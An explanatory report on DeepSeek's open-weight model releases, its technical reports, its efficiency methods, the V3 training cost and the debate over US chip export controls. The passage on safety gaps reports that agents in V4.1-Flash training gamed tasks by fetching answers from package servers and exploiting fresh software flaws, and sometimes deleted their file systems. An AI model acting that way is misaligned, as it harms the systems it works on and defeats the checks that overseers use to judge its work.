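# DeepSeek's model releases and technical reports

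## What does DeepSeek publish, and how open is it?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence lab in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started it in 2023, and High-Flyer funds it. The lab builds large language models, the kind of system that runs chatbots and coding assistants. It sells access to them through an API, which lets other people's software send requests to models on DeepSeek's servers. Since November 2023 it has also put almost every major model online for anyone to download for free, usually with a long report on how the lab built it.

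A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that it learns in training. A model has open weights if anyone may download the weights and run the model, whether or not the training data and code are public. The accompanying technical report describes how the lab built, trained and tested the model. Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of one. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text across trillions of tokens. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent that uses software tools to work through tasks.

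DeepSeek's main models since V2 are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Each model therefore has a total parameter count and a smaller count of parameters active for any one token.

| Released | Model | Parameters (active per token) | Licence for the weights | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Coder | up to 33 billion (all) | DeepSeek's own | GitHub, Hugging Face |
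| November 2023 | LLM | 7 and 67 billion (all) | DeepSeek's own | GitHub, Hugging Face |
| May 2024 | V2 | 236 billion (21 billion) | DeepSeek's own | GitHub, Hugging Face |
| December 2024 | V3 | 671 billion (37 billion) | DeepSeek's own | GitHub, Hugging Face |
| January 2025 | R1 | 671 billion (37 billion) | MIT | GitHub, Hugging Face; later *Nature* |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | 671 billion (37 billion) | MIT | Hugging Face |
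| 24 April 2026 | V4 preview | Pro: 1.6 trillion (49 billion); Flash: 284 billion (13 billion) | MIT | Hugging Face |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | 552 billion (8 billion reading, 16 billion writing), plus a 196-billion lookup memory | none named in the announcement | Hugging Face |

The exact dates come from DeepSeek's *Transparency* page and, for V4.1-Flash, from the announcement by DeepSeek (2026).

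### How the releases work

DeepSeek tends to publish new methods before it releases the models that use them. Around the turn of 2026, DeepSeek's Zhenda Xie and colleagues posted a paper on manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), a way of keeping signals stable as they pass through a network's layers, and the V4 models included it in April. Engram, a lookup memory that sits beside the main network, took longer to go from its paper, published in January 2026, to a model. In April, the V4 report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), listed that line of work and image input among its future directions, and V4.1-Flash arrived with both in September. The method papers and the last page of the previous report therefore give readers a fair idea of what the next model will contain.

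In the V2 and V3 reports, DeepSeek linked to GitHub, a site for software code, for the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), although the files themselves were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. For V4 and V4.1-Flash, it links directly to Hugging Face.

The licences changed more. Up to V3's first release, DeepSeek put its code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the material. It released the weights under its own terms, which allowed commercial use but banned certain applications, including military use. With R1, DeepSeek moved the weights to MIT as well. The V4 model card (DeepSeek, 2026) lists MIT for both weights and code, and NVIDIA lists the same licence for the July 2026 update of V4-Flash. Under acceptable use, the V4 card cites DeepSeek's terms of service for API customers but only the MIT licence for people who download the weights, so the old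 list of banned uses no longer applies to them.

In September 2026, DeepSeek retired V4-Flash from its API and gave V4-Pro's API customers four days' notice that, from 14 September, all their requests for that model would go to V4.1-Flash instead. Businesses that had downloaded V4-Pro could keep using it, provided they owned machines big enough to run its 1.6 trillion parameters, which few do.

DeepSeek also releases some of the software it uses. Over one week in February 2025 it published infrastructure code including DeepGEMM, a library for fast matrix arithmetic on AI chips, and 3FS, a file system that spreads data over many machines. It has released more since. For V4, its engineers wrote a routine that lets chips compute while they exchange data, tested it on Nvidia and Huawei Ascend hardware, and released the Nvidia version.

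### An audit of three reports

The table below compares what DeepSeek disclosed about V3, V4 and V4.1-Flash. V4.1-Flash has its own report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The H800 is a chip with reduced interconnect speed that Nvidia sold to China until US rules barred the sales in October 2023.

| Item | V3 | V4 | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | released | released | released |
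| Architecture | described in full | described in full, with reference code | described in full |
| Hyper-parameters | listed | listed, with gaps | listed |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion (Flash), 33 trillion (Pro) | 45 trillion, text and images |
| Data sources | categories; a little more in 2025 | categories | categories; Common Crawl named for image data |
| Training code | some libraries | some libraries | some libraries |
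| Hardware | 2,048 H800 chips | chip type and number not given | chip type and number not given |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | not given | not given |
| Safety tests | no section | no section | no section; hacking skill scored as a capability |

DeepSeek publishes its hyper-parameters, the settings researchers choose before and during training, in enough detail for a rival to copy them. V4-Pro has 61 layers and 384 routed experts per layer, six of them active for each token. It trained on batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, with a peak learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights) of 0.0002. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that V4.1-Flash's learning rate fell to a tenth of its value between 28 trillion and 40 trillion tokens into training.

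The GPU-hours are the clearest step backwards. DeepSeek printed them for V3, and they became the most quoted number it has ever published. For V4 and V4.1-Flash it gives neither the hours nor a count of chips, and no reason for leaving them out. (Chip counts are a touchy subject for a Chinese lab under US export controls, which may be reason enough, but that is a guess.)

Some of the gap can be filled from outside. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

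- V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

So training V4-Pro took roughly three times as much computation as training V3. Converting that to GPU-hours requires the speed of the chips and the share of that speed the training software achieved, but DeepSeek discloses neither for V4.

Data is the weakest row in all three columns. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the V4 corpus contains "mathematical contents, codes, web pages, long documents, and other high-quality categories". The model card adds that some of the data is public and some is licensed from third parties, but it names no suppliers. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scored DeepSeek's disclosures about data for the V3 and R1 generation in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. DeepSeek got zero on each of the first ten indicators, which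 cover where the data came from and who worked on it. They cover basic information, such as the name of the lab's web crawler and how a site owner can block it. The assessors found that somebody had asked DeepSeek for the crawler's name on GitHub and had received no answer. DeepSeek does earn points for explaining which models generated its synthetic data and for describing in general terms how it filters the data it collects.

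Two passages show how much a reader can learn from these reports, and where the learning stops.

V4's training runs were unstable. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts, kept spiking, and going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. DeepSeek's researchers traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing (the step that picks experts for each token) seemed to make worse. They found two remedies. One is to choose the experts with a slightly older copy of the network's weights, so that the routing and the rest of the network stop reacting to each other at the same instant. This makes training about 20% slower, so the system does it only for a while after a spike. The other is to clamp the values of two components inside the network, keeping one between −10 and 10 and the other at or below 10.

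Both work, but the researchers write that "a comprehensive theoretical understanding of their underlying mechanisms remains an open question". Few companies would publish that about their flagship product, and it is useful to anyone training a model of this size. However, the researchers don't give the age of the older weights, how long the system stays in the special mode, or how often spikes occurred, so another lab would have to work out these details for itself. V4.1-Flash, which keeps the clamp, trained without any instability, according to its report.

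The second passage is in the V4.1-Flash report, where DeepSeek writes that its post-training "introduces no algorithmic innovation" and that all the substantive changes are in the data pipeline. (This is a bit modest. The same report describes a dial from 1 to 100 for how long the model reasons, and a new reward for teams of agents.) The pipeline manufactures practice tasks for agents. For coding tasks it starts from work sessions of employees and partners, or from popular public repositories on GitHub:

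1. One agent checks that a project can run in a sealed container, picks a starting point in its history and designs a task with tests.
2. Another builds the container and removes traces that would leak the solution.
3. Several more attempt the task while an inspector looks for errors and for ways to cheat.
4. A repair agent fixes what the inspector finds, and the task goes round again.

By DeepSeek's account, the task factory is what matters most in V4.1's post-training, but DeepSeek has not released it. The report contains the description above and links to the finished weights and several libraries. It does not provide the tasks, the containers or the instructions to the agents, and it does not give the number of tasks or the popularity threshold for repositories. Outsiders also cannot check the claim that better data accounts for "essentially all" of the gains from post-training, because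 DeepSeek does not show a run of the same recipe on the old data. Readers could learn most of what made V3 good from its report, but the equivalent knowledge for V4.1-Flash is in a dataset that nobody outside DeepSeek has seen.

Safety testing is the other large gap, and it matters more because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. The V4.1-Flash report openly describes misbehaviour in training. Agents exploited recently disclosed software flaws, tried to fetch answers from package servers, and sometimes deleted the file system they were working in. The report also measures cyber-attack skill with ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. V4.1-Flash succeeds 15.3% of the time, against 1.8% for V4-Flash. DeepSeek presents this as progress and asks users to apply it responsibly. The report doesn't test what the model does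 when a user asks for help with something harmful, or estimate how easily someone could train it to stop refusing.

### R1 and the referees

R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, is the only flagship that has gone through a journal's peer review. Eight experts reviewed the paper, and *Nature* published it in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. According to *Nature*'s news coverage, DeepSeek responded to the referees by describing the model in human terms less often and adding detail on the training data and safety. The supplement includes a safety evaluation of the kind missing from the table above.

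The journal paper also contains the best description of V3's data to date. V3's base model was trained on "plain web pages and e-books", with no synthetic data added on purpose, though DeepSeek's researchers noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Stanford CRFM's assessors quote this description but complain that it doesn't say whether DeepSeek crawled the e-books or took them from an existing dataset. The description names only two categories of data, but that is more than the V3 report gave, and DeepSeek disclosed it only when publishing in a journal. DeepSeek released the V4 and V4.1-Flash reports itself.

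Most other scrutiny comes from people with a stake in the matter. For example, Jack Clark, who writes the widely read newsletter *Import AI*, co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek.

### Open weights or open source?

DeepSeek calls its models open source. The label is fair for the weights and the published code, because the MIT licence is an open-source licence. It does not fit the whole system under the definition of open-source AI adopted in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition for software. The AI definition requires the complete code used to train the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. V3, V4 and V4.1-Flash meet neither requirement, so "open weights" is the accurate term.

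DeepSeek is still far more open than the most closed labs. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report", from March 2023, withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method, and OpenAI did not release the weights. The report did describe safety tests at length, including attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. DeepSeek's reports explain much more about how to build a model, but much less about how it behaves under attack.

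The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, goes further than either with its OLMo models, releasing the weights, training code, intermediate checkpoints and training data. Its models are much smaller and less capable than DeepSeek's, and a non-profit has less to lose by showing where its text came from. But a researcher can search OLMo's training data for a test question, and a novelist can search it for her book, while for V4 they would have to ask DeepSeek.

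## How do DeepSeek's methods make models cheaper to train and run?

DeepSeek's reports describe dozens of ways to make models cheaper, most of which either reduce the arithmetic done for each token or reduce how much the model stores about the text it has already processed. Reducing arithmetic did more to lower the cost of training V3. Since then, DeepSeek has focused mainly on storing less, because a coding agent may give a model hundreds of thousands of tokens to process before the model writes any code.

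### Attention and the KV cache

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers. A layer uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. For every token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are shorter lists of numbers. It multiplies the newest token's query by the key of each earlier token to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Each layer has many units, called heads, that do this in parallel.

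The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of computing them again. The cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read it to generate each new token. Every user also needs a separate cache, so cache size limits how many requests a machine can handle at once.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
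| LLM 67B (2023) | about 389 KB | 389 GB |
| V3 (2024) | about 70 KB | 70 GB |
| V4-Flash (April 2026) | about 3.6 KB | 3.6 GB |
| V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 890 bytes | 0.9 GB |

The first and third rows are calculated from ratios in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, which reports that the newest model's cache is 437 times smaller than the first model's and about four times smaller than V4-Flash's. The last column is hypothetical for the two older models, which can't process a million tokens.

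### Multi-head latent attention

V2 introduced the first big cut, multi-head latent attention, and V3 kept it. Where an ordinary layer stores the keys and values of every head, this one computes a single compressed list for each token:

c = W · h

Here h is the layer's representation of the token, W is a matrix learned in training, and c is the result. In V3, h has 7,168 numbers and c has 512, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Two more learned matrices can rebuild the keys and values of all 128 heads from c. The cache holds c and one extra key of 64 numbers, which encodes the token's position and is shared by all the heads.

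- V3: (512 + 64) values × 61 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 70 KB per token
- Ordinary attention of the same shape: 2 × 128 heads × 128 values × 61 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 4 MB per token

Rebuilding the keys of every earlier token would cancel much of the gain, but the software can avoid doing so. If q is the new token's query, c is an earlier token's stored list, and U is the matrix that rebuilds the keys, the score is q · (Uc), which equals (Uᵀq) · c. The software can therefore transform the one new query and compare it directly with the stored lists. This wouldn't work if the rebuilt keys included position, because position enters as a rotation that differs from token to token and would fall between the query and U, so the model uses a separate 64-number key for position.

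The 57-fold saving over ordinary attention somewhat overstates V3's advantage, because most large models of 2024 already let groups of heads share keys and values. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) compares V3's 70 KB per token with 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 327 KB for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. V3's cache was therefore about five to seven times smaller than those of these competitors. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives 0.07 MB per token for V2, which has one layer fewer than V3.

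### Mixture of experts

After attention, each layer passes the token through a feed-forward network. These networks hold most of a model's parameters. V3 splits the network into experts in all but its first three layers. Each of the other 58 layers has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 routed experts, of which eight process any given token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, so it does roughly eleven times as much arithmetic per token. Running V3 still requires enough memory for all 671 billion parameters.

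The difficulty is keeping the experts equally busy. They sit on different chips, and when too many tokens go to one expert, the other chips wait for it. The usual remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. V3 relies mainly on a simpler rule:

1. For each token, the router gives every expert i a score sᵢ between 0 and 1.
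2. It adds a bias bᵢ to each score and picks the eight experts with the highest totals.
3. It weights the outputs of those eight by their original scores, without the bias.
4. After each training step, it lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount.

Suppose two experts are candidates for the last of the eight places, with scores of 0.60 and 0.59. If the first is overloaded and the second underloaded, the gap between their totals of score plus bias shrinks by 0.002 at each step, and after six steps the second expert takes the place. Its output is still weighted by its score of 0.59, because the bias affects only which experts are selected.

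DeepSeek compared the rule with the penalty on a model of 229 billion parameters, trained on 578 billion tokens. With the rule, the model scored higher on school maths problems (74.5% against 70.7%) and a coding test (46.3% against 40.2%), but slightly lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (67.2% against 68.3%).

A smaller experiment in the same report suggests that the bias itself isn't what helps. The usual penalty demands balance within each text, whereas the bias balances the load over a whole batch of texts, so a file full of code can lean on the experts that are good at code. When the researchers applied the penalty to whole batches as well, a model of a billion parameters reached the same loss as with the bias: 2.253, against 2.258 for the per-text penalty. (V3 keeps a very weak per-text penalty anyway, to prevent extreme cases.)

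Two engineering changes made V3's training cheaper still. The first was to use 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones in most of the large matrix multiplications, which in theory doubles their speed. Because 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, the engineers scaled them in small groups to limit the errors caused by extreme values, and kept sensitive parts such as attention and the router at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's. The second change was to overlap computation with communication between machines, which took about as long as the computation itself. The engineers paired the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another, so the chips could compute on one while data for the other was in transit.

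### Selecting what to read

Multi-head latent attention makes each cache entry smaller, but a new token still has to attend to every entry. V3.2 removed that requirement with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek added by training an existing model further. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), this was the only architectural change from the previous version.

A small component called the lightning indexer first scores every earlier token s for the current token t:

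I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) · ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

The indexer has its own short queries and keys. In each of its heads, it multiplies the query by a token's key, replaces a negative result with zero (ReLU), and applies a weight that depends on the current token. It adds up the results across heads to get the token's score, and the main attention then runs only on the tokens with the highest scores.

The indexer needs little compute per comparison because it has few heads and works in 8 bits. But it still compares every token with every earlier one, so, as *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) notes, its total compute grows with the square of the text's length. V3.2 moved this all-pairs comparison into a component that uses less compute, but did not eliminate it. V3.2 also did not shrink the cache, because any token might be selected later and the model has to keep them all, along with the indexer's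 own keys.

### V4: merging tokens

V4 shortens the list itself. Its layers merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens into one, as a weighted average with learned weights, and most of them alternate between a mild form of merging and a drastic one. In V4-Pro, a text of a million tokens works out like this:

- **Compressed sparse attention** merges every 4 tokens, which leaves 250,000 entries. A lightning indexer scores them, and the layer attends to the best 1,024.
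- **Heavily compressed attention** merges every 128 tokens, which leaves about 7,800 entries. The layer attends to all of them.

A layer with mild compression therefore reads about 0.4% of its entries in fair detail, and the next layer reads a very coarse summary of everything. Each mildly compressed entry also draws on the four tokens before its own block, which softens the boundaries between blocks. Every layer also attends to the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words tend to matter most and because a token can't use the merged entry for its own block.

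In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. These comparisons are calculated for a length V3.2 can't process, since it handles only 128,000 tokens. On a short question, though, attention is a small part of the work, and V4-Pro should need more arithmetic than V3.2 because it has 49 billion active parameters to V3.2's 37 billion.

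### V4.1-Flash: sharing between layers

An agent that fixes a bug may read a whole repository and then change ten lines. V4.1-Flash's design suits such tasks because the model uses half as much compute to read a token as to write one.

V4.1-Flash has 40 layers. In an ordinary model, each layer computes keys and values from its own input, so every prompt token has to pass through all the layers before the model can write anything. In V4.1-Flash, the upper 20 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, so all but the last 128 prompt tokens can stop there. Those 128 continue through the upper layers to fill their windows of recent text. As a result, the model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. DeepSeek credits the idea to YOCO, a 2024 design in which the upper half of a model reuses a cache made by the lower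 half.

The layers also share what they store. The bottom two layers use only the window of recent text. Of the remaining 38, only four write entries to the long-range cache. Three of these are in the lower half and store one entry for every two tokens, while the fourth is in the upper half and stores one for every token. The other 34 layers reuse the entries of a layer below. Most also reuse that layer's selection of 512 entries, but four run the indexer again to make a new selection.

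DeepSeek stores the entries in 4 bits per number, about half the space they took in V4. It doesn't print the sum behind its 890 bytes, but the published settings reproduce it exactly:

- Entries per token: 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5
- Bytes per entry: 256 for 512 four-bit values, 32 for their scaling factors, and 68 for the indexer's key = 356
- 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes

Sharing also reduces computation. In the upper half, the first indexer scans the whole text and selects at most 16,384 candidates, and the later indexers search only those. By DeepSeek's count, generating one token takes only a quarter more computation with a text of a million tokens than with one of 4,000.

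### What the shortcuts cost

Some of these methods lose nothing when the model runs. V3's compressed lists and V4.1's split between lower and upper layers limit what the model can learn, but DeepSeek trains it under those limits from the start. Other methods are approximations. An indexer can miss an important sentence, and merging tokens loses some of the differences between them. Four-bit storage rounds the numbers, although DeepSeek trains the model with this rounding so that it can adapt.

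DeepSeek uses one approximation when a user resumes a conversation. It keeps the long-range cache for at least 72 hours but the windows of recent text for only minutes. Restoring a lost window exactly would require rerunning 128 tokens for every layer involved. The software instead reruns 128 tokens in total, which gives a slightly wrong result. The model's internal state for the same text can therefore differ depending on where the stored part ended.

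DeepSeek calls the loss from 4-bit storage "marginal" and the loss from the restored windows "negligible", but gives no scores for either. It acknowledges that the new design has "robustness boundaries that have yet to be fully characterized", and names selection errors and restored windows as the most likely sources of problems.

DeepSeek published scores for V4 on MRCR, an OpenAI test of finding the right passage in a very long conversation. V4-Pro scored 83.5 at a million tokens, against 76.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its retrieval declined visibly beyond 128,000 tokens. The V4.1-Flash report has no such test, even though that model compresses its cache much more. It does include LongBench-V2, a set of questions about long documents, on which V4.1-Flash's base model (before post-training) scores 45.2, against 51.5 for V4-Pro's. On SimpleQA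 Verified, a test of factual recall, the scores are 42.3 and 55.2. DeepSeek describes the two as "fully on par", which is fair for coding but overstates V4.1-Flash's performance on these two tests.

After post-training, V4.1-Flash does well on DeepSeek's own runs of agent benchmarks. It resolves 74.2% of the programming tasks in DeepSWE, against 74.0% for Claude Opus 5. That result depends on the software around the model, and the score is 65.5% when the same weights run inside OpenCode, a popular coding tool. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model scores 31.2%, against 51.8% for Opus 5. DeepSeek warns that similar benchmark scores don't mean the model equals the best closed models on difficult work.

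Outsiders have tested some of these methods. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes running V4-Flash's downloaded weights on two Nvidia chips. The model had 21 layers that select 512 entries each and 20 that read the heavily merged cache, as DeepSeek describes. *Self-Indexing Attention for Compression-Compatible Sparse Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) reports a heavier test, in which researchers sent V4-Flash 144 requests, each with about 128,000 tokens to read and 32,000 to write. The standard setup could handle 25 at once and failed the test. An add-on called HiSparse raised that to 71, and compressing the indexer's cache to one bit per number raised it to 96. The one-bit version got 228 of 480 attempts at competition maths problems right, compared with 234 for the original format. Memory was still the bottleneck even with V4-Flash's small cache, which supports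 DeepSeek's decision to shrink the cache again.

*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) provides indirect evidence on V4.1's reuse of selections. It tests what appears to be the same idea on V3.2, with only a fraction of the layers choosing their own tokens. When a quarter or an eighth of the layers did so, the losses on three long-text benchmarks were too small to tell from chance. At one in 32, the score on LongBench v2 fell by 29.8 points, or by 5.2 if the researchers first trained the model to work with fewer selections. In V4.1-Flash, eight of 38 layers make a selection, which is well within the range where the tests found no clear loss. But the tests cover only the sharing of selections, and V4.1-Flash also shares the stored entries.

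None of these trials checks DeepSeek's headline scores, but competitors have endorsed the methods in a different way, by building them into their own models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, uses multi-head latent attention and a mixture of experts close to V3's, and Zhipu's GLM-5, from February 2026, uses the sparse attention of V3.2. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) also takes up the lightning indexer, although a research paper is weaker evidence of adoption than a released model. DeepSeek has borrowed from competitors too. It trained V4 with Muon, a method for updating the weights that Moonshot's researchers had earlier adapted to large models.

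## What did DeepSeek-V3 cost, and did it show that export controls fail?

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which is credible for one training run. In January 2025 many people took this for the cost of catching up with American AI, and some concluded that US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, had failed. The figure is weak evidence about the controls, because it leaves out most of what DeepSeek had spent, and because one run on 2,048 chips can't show what happens when a lab needs a million.

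### The cost table

DeepSeek's engineers priced each GPU-hour at $2, an assumed rent for an H800.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training lasted about 54 days on the lab's cluster, at 3.7 days per trillion tokens. Context extension, a further stage of training, taught V3 to handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The engineers never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint, so the total leaves out no failed attempts at the final run.

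The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the total also excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a model to see what it contributes.) A price per GPU-hour doesn't cover researchers' salaries either.

DeepSeek's September 2025 *Nature* paper reports a separate cost for R1 of $294,000, for 147,000 H800-hours. About 101,000 of those hours went into R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, 41,000 into R1 itself, and 5,000 into preparing training examples. R1 started from V3's base model, so the combined cost of the two is about $5.9 million. R1's cost also helps explain why V3's post-training looks so cheap, at 5,000 GPU-hours. V3 learned to reason partly by training on the outputs of an R1-series model, and those 5,000 hours can't include the training of that model.

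### Checking the figure

The rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3's pre-training. Dividing by the reported time gives the speed of each chip:

- 2.664 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.59 × 10⁹ chip-seconds
- 3.29 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.59 × 10⁹ ≈ 343 trillion operations a second

An H800 can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and twice that on the 8-bit numbers V3 used for most of its large multiplications. DeepSeek therefore got about 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak, which is unremarkable. Meta reported using 30.84 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, which do this arithmetic at the same speed as H800s. The same calculation for Llama gives 341 trillion operations a second per GPU. Training V3 took less than a tenth of Llama's GPU-hours because it required less than a tenth of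 the arithmetic.

DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, but that doesn't prove they are true. Anyone can count V3's parameters in the downloaded weights, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens and chips it used. If it had used twice as many of both as it reported, the speed per chip would come out the same. The check could only expose an absurdly low figure, because the run would have needed about 460,000 GPU-hours even at the chips' full 8-bit speed.

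The table below estimates what pre-training the later flagships, whose GPU-hours DeepSeek has not published, would have cost at V3's speed and V3's rent.

| Model | Operations | Relative to V3 | H800-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 2.7 million (reported) | $5.3 million |
| V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 | 2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 | 7.9 million | $15.7 million |
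| V4.1-Flash | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 | 3.5 million | $7.0 million |

These are rough estimates. The formula omits the computation for attention itself, DeepSeek may have used faster chips, and the last row assumes that every training token passes through all 16 billion parameters that V4.1-Flash uses to generate text. Still, V4-Pro's final run would have to cost several times this estimate to reach $100 million.

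### What DeepSeek spent as a company

High-Flyer had about 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, before the US barred their sale to China in 2022. The best-known outside estimate of DeepSeek's later holdings, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s (a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market). SemiAnalysis also estimated spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

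Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the cost of those 50,000 chips at around $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster would have cost $41 million, seven times the $5.576 million in DeepSeek's table, and they would make up only 4% of the fleet. DeepSeek has never published a count of its chips. Even if SemiAnalysis's estimate was two or three times too high, the company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on hardware, and the $5.576 million covers the use of a small part of it for two months.

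### January 2025

The V3 report had been online for almost a month before the stock market reacted. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and its app climbed to the top of Apple's App Store, which NBC DFW reported had "roiled U.S. markets". On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

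Investors were comparing the cost of one training run with the budgets of whole companies. Analysts at Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because it left out research and experiments, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That is a fair complaint about how people used the number, but DeepSeek had disclosed the omission right beside the table. Investors who sold also assumed that cheaper training would mean fewer chip sales. Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion that October.

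John Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution that January, argued that DeepSeek had shown the limits of chip controls, since a shortage of powerful hardware had probably pushed its engineers towards efficiency. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later called the controls a failure. Clark had made part of this case before the panic, in the May 2024 newsletter *Import AI 372*. He noted that DeepSeek had trained V2 on H800s and called the model significantly more efficient than others in its class. He took it as a sign that China had many teams capable of real invention despite the restrictions, and predicted that "Made in China" would become as normal for AI models as for electric cars.

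The H800 is the best evidence that the controls shaped DeepSeek's engineering. The rules of October 2022 covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold the H800 with fast arithmetic but slower links. DeepSeek then wrote software that overlapped communication with computation to hide the delay from the slower links. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates that such software needs one gigabyte a second of bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations a second, and advises chip makers that faster links bring diminishing returns beyond that point.

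Limiting the speed of the links between chips was therefore a weak control. But US officials had already dropped that criterion in October 2023, more than a year before V3 came out, when they barred the H800 for its arithmetic speed. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the earlier rule had allowed, so the model showed the weakness of that rule. Slow links also explain only some of the savings, since a mixture of experts or a smaller KV cache is just as useful to a lab with unlimited H100s.

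### Amodei's reply

Amodei published the most detailed defence of the controls, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, two days after the crash. He has a commercial interest in the controls because they restrict a competitor's supplies, while Huang has the opposite interest. The essay accepts the $5.576 million figure and argues that it was not unusual.

Amodei's central calculation assumes that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's", so by early 2025 an equally good model should have cost three or four times less. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by a margin worth about another factor of two in cost, so a cost around eight times lower would have been on trend. If "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $50 million, V3 was between 3.6 and 9 times cheaper,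 which is on trend or somewhat short of it.

Amodei acknowledges that the fourfold rate is a guess. In 2020 his team published an estimate of 1.68 times a year for better algorithms alone. At that rate, the expected saving would be about 3.4-fold, and V3 would have beaten the trend. The true rate is probably higher, because chips and software improve too. But nobody outside Anthropic can check what Sonnet cost or whether the company counted costs the same way DeepSeek did.

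Amodei next claims that when training gets cheaper, labs build better models instead of saving the money. This claim doesn't depend on the exact rate, and DeepSeek's later models support it. By the estimates above, V4-Flash took about a fifth less computation than V3, and its base model beats V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's internal benchmarks. DeepSeek could have stopped at V4-Flash, but it also trained V4-Pro, which took three times as much computation as V3.

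From this Amodei concluded that the number of chips would matter more over time. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and the question was whether China could get that many chips. He argued that a smuggler might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. He therefore didn't think DeepSeek's 50,000 chips showed that the controls had failed, because he believed they weren't designed to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands.

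The essay is less convincing on how the controls had affected DeepSeek so far. Amodei wrote that the lab was not substantially shorter of resources than its American competitors, and that the controls were not the main cause of its innovations. But in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang had said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that the bans on advanced chips were. Liang also thought that Chinese labs might need four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Liang's account contradicts a step in Amodei's argument but supports the conclusion, because it means the controls were already holding DeepSeek back.

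### Did DeepSeek use restricted chips?

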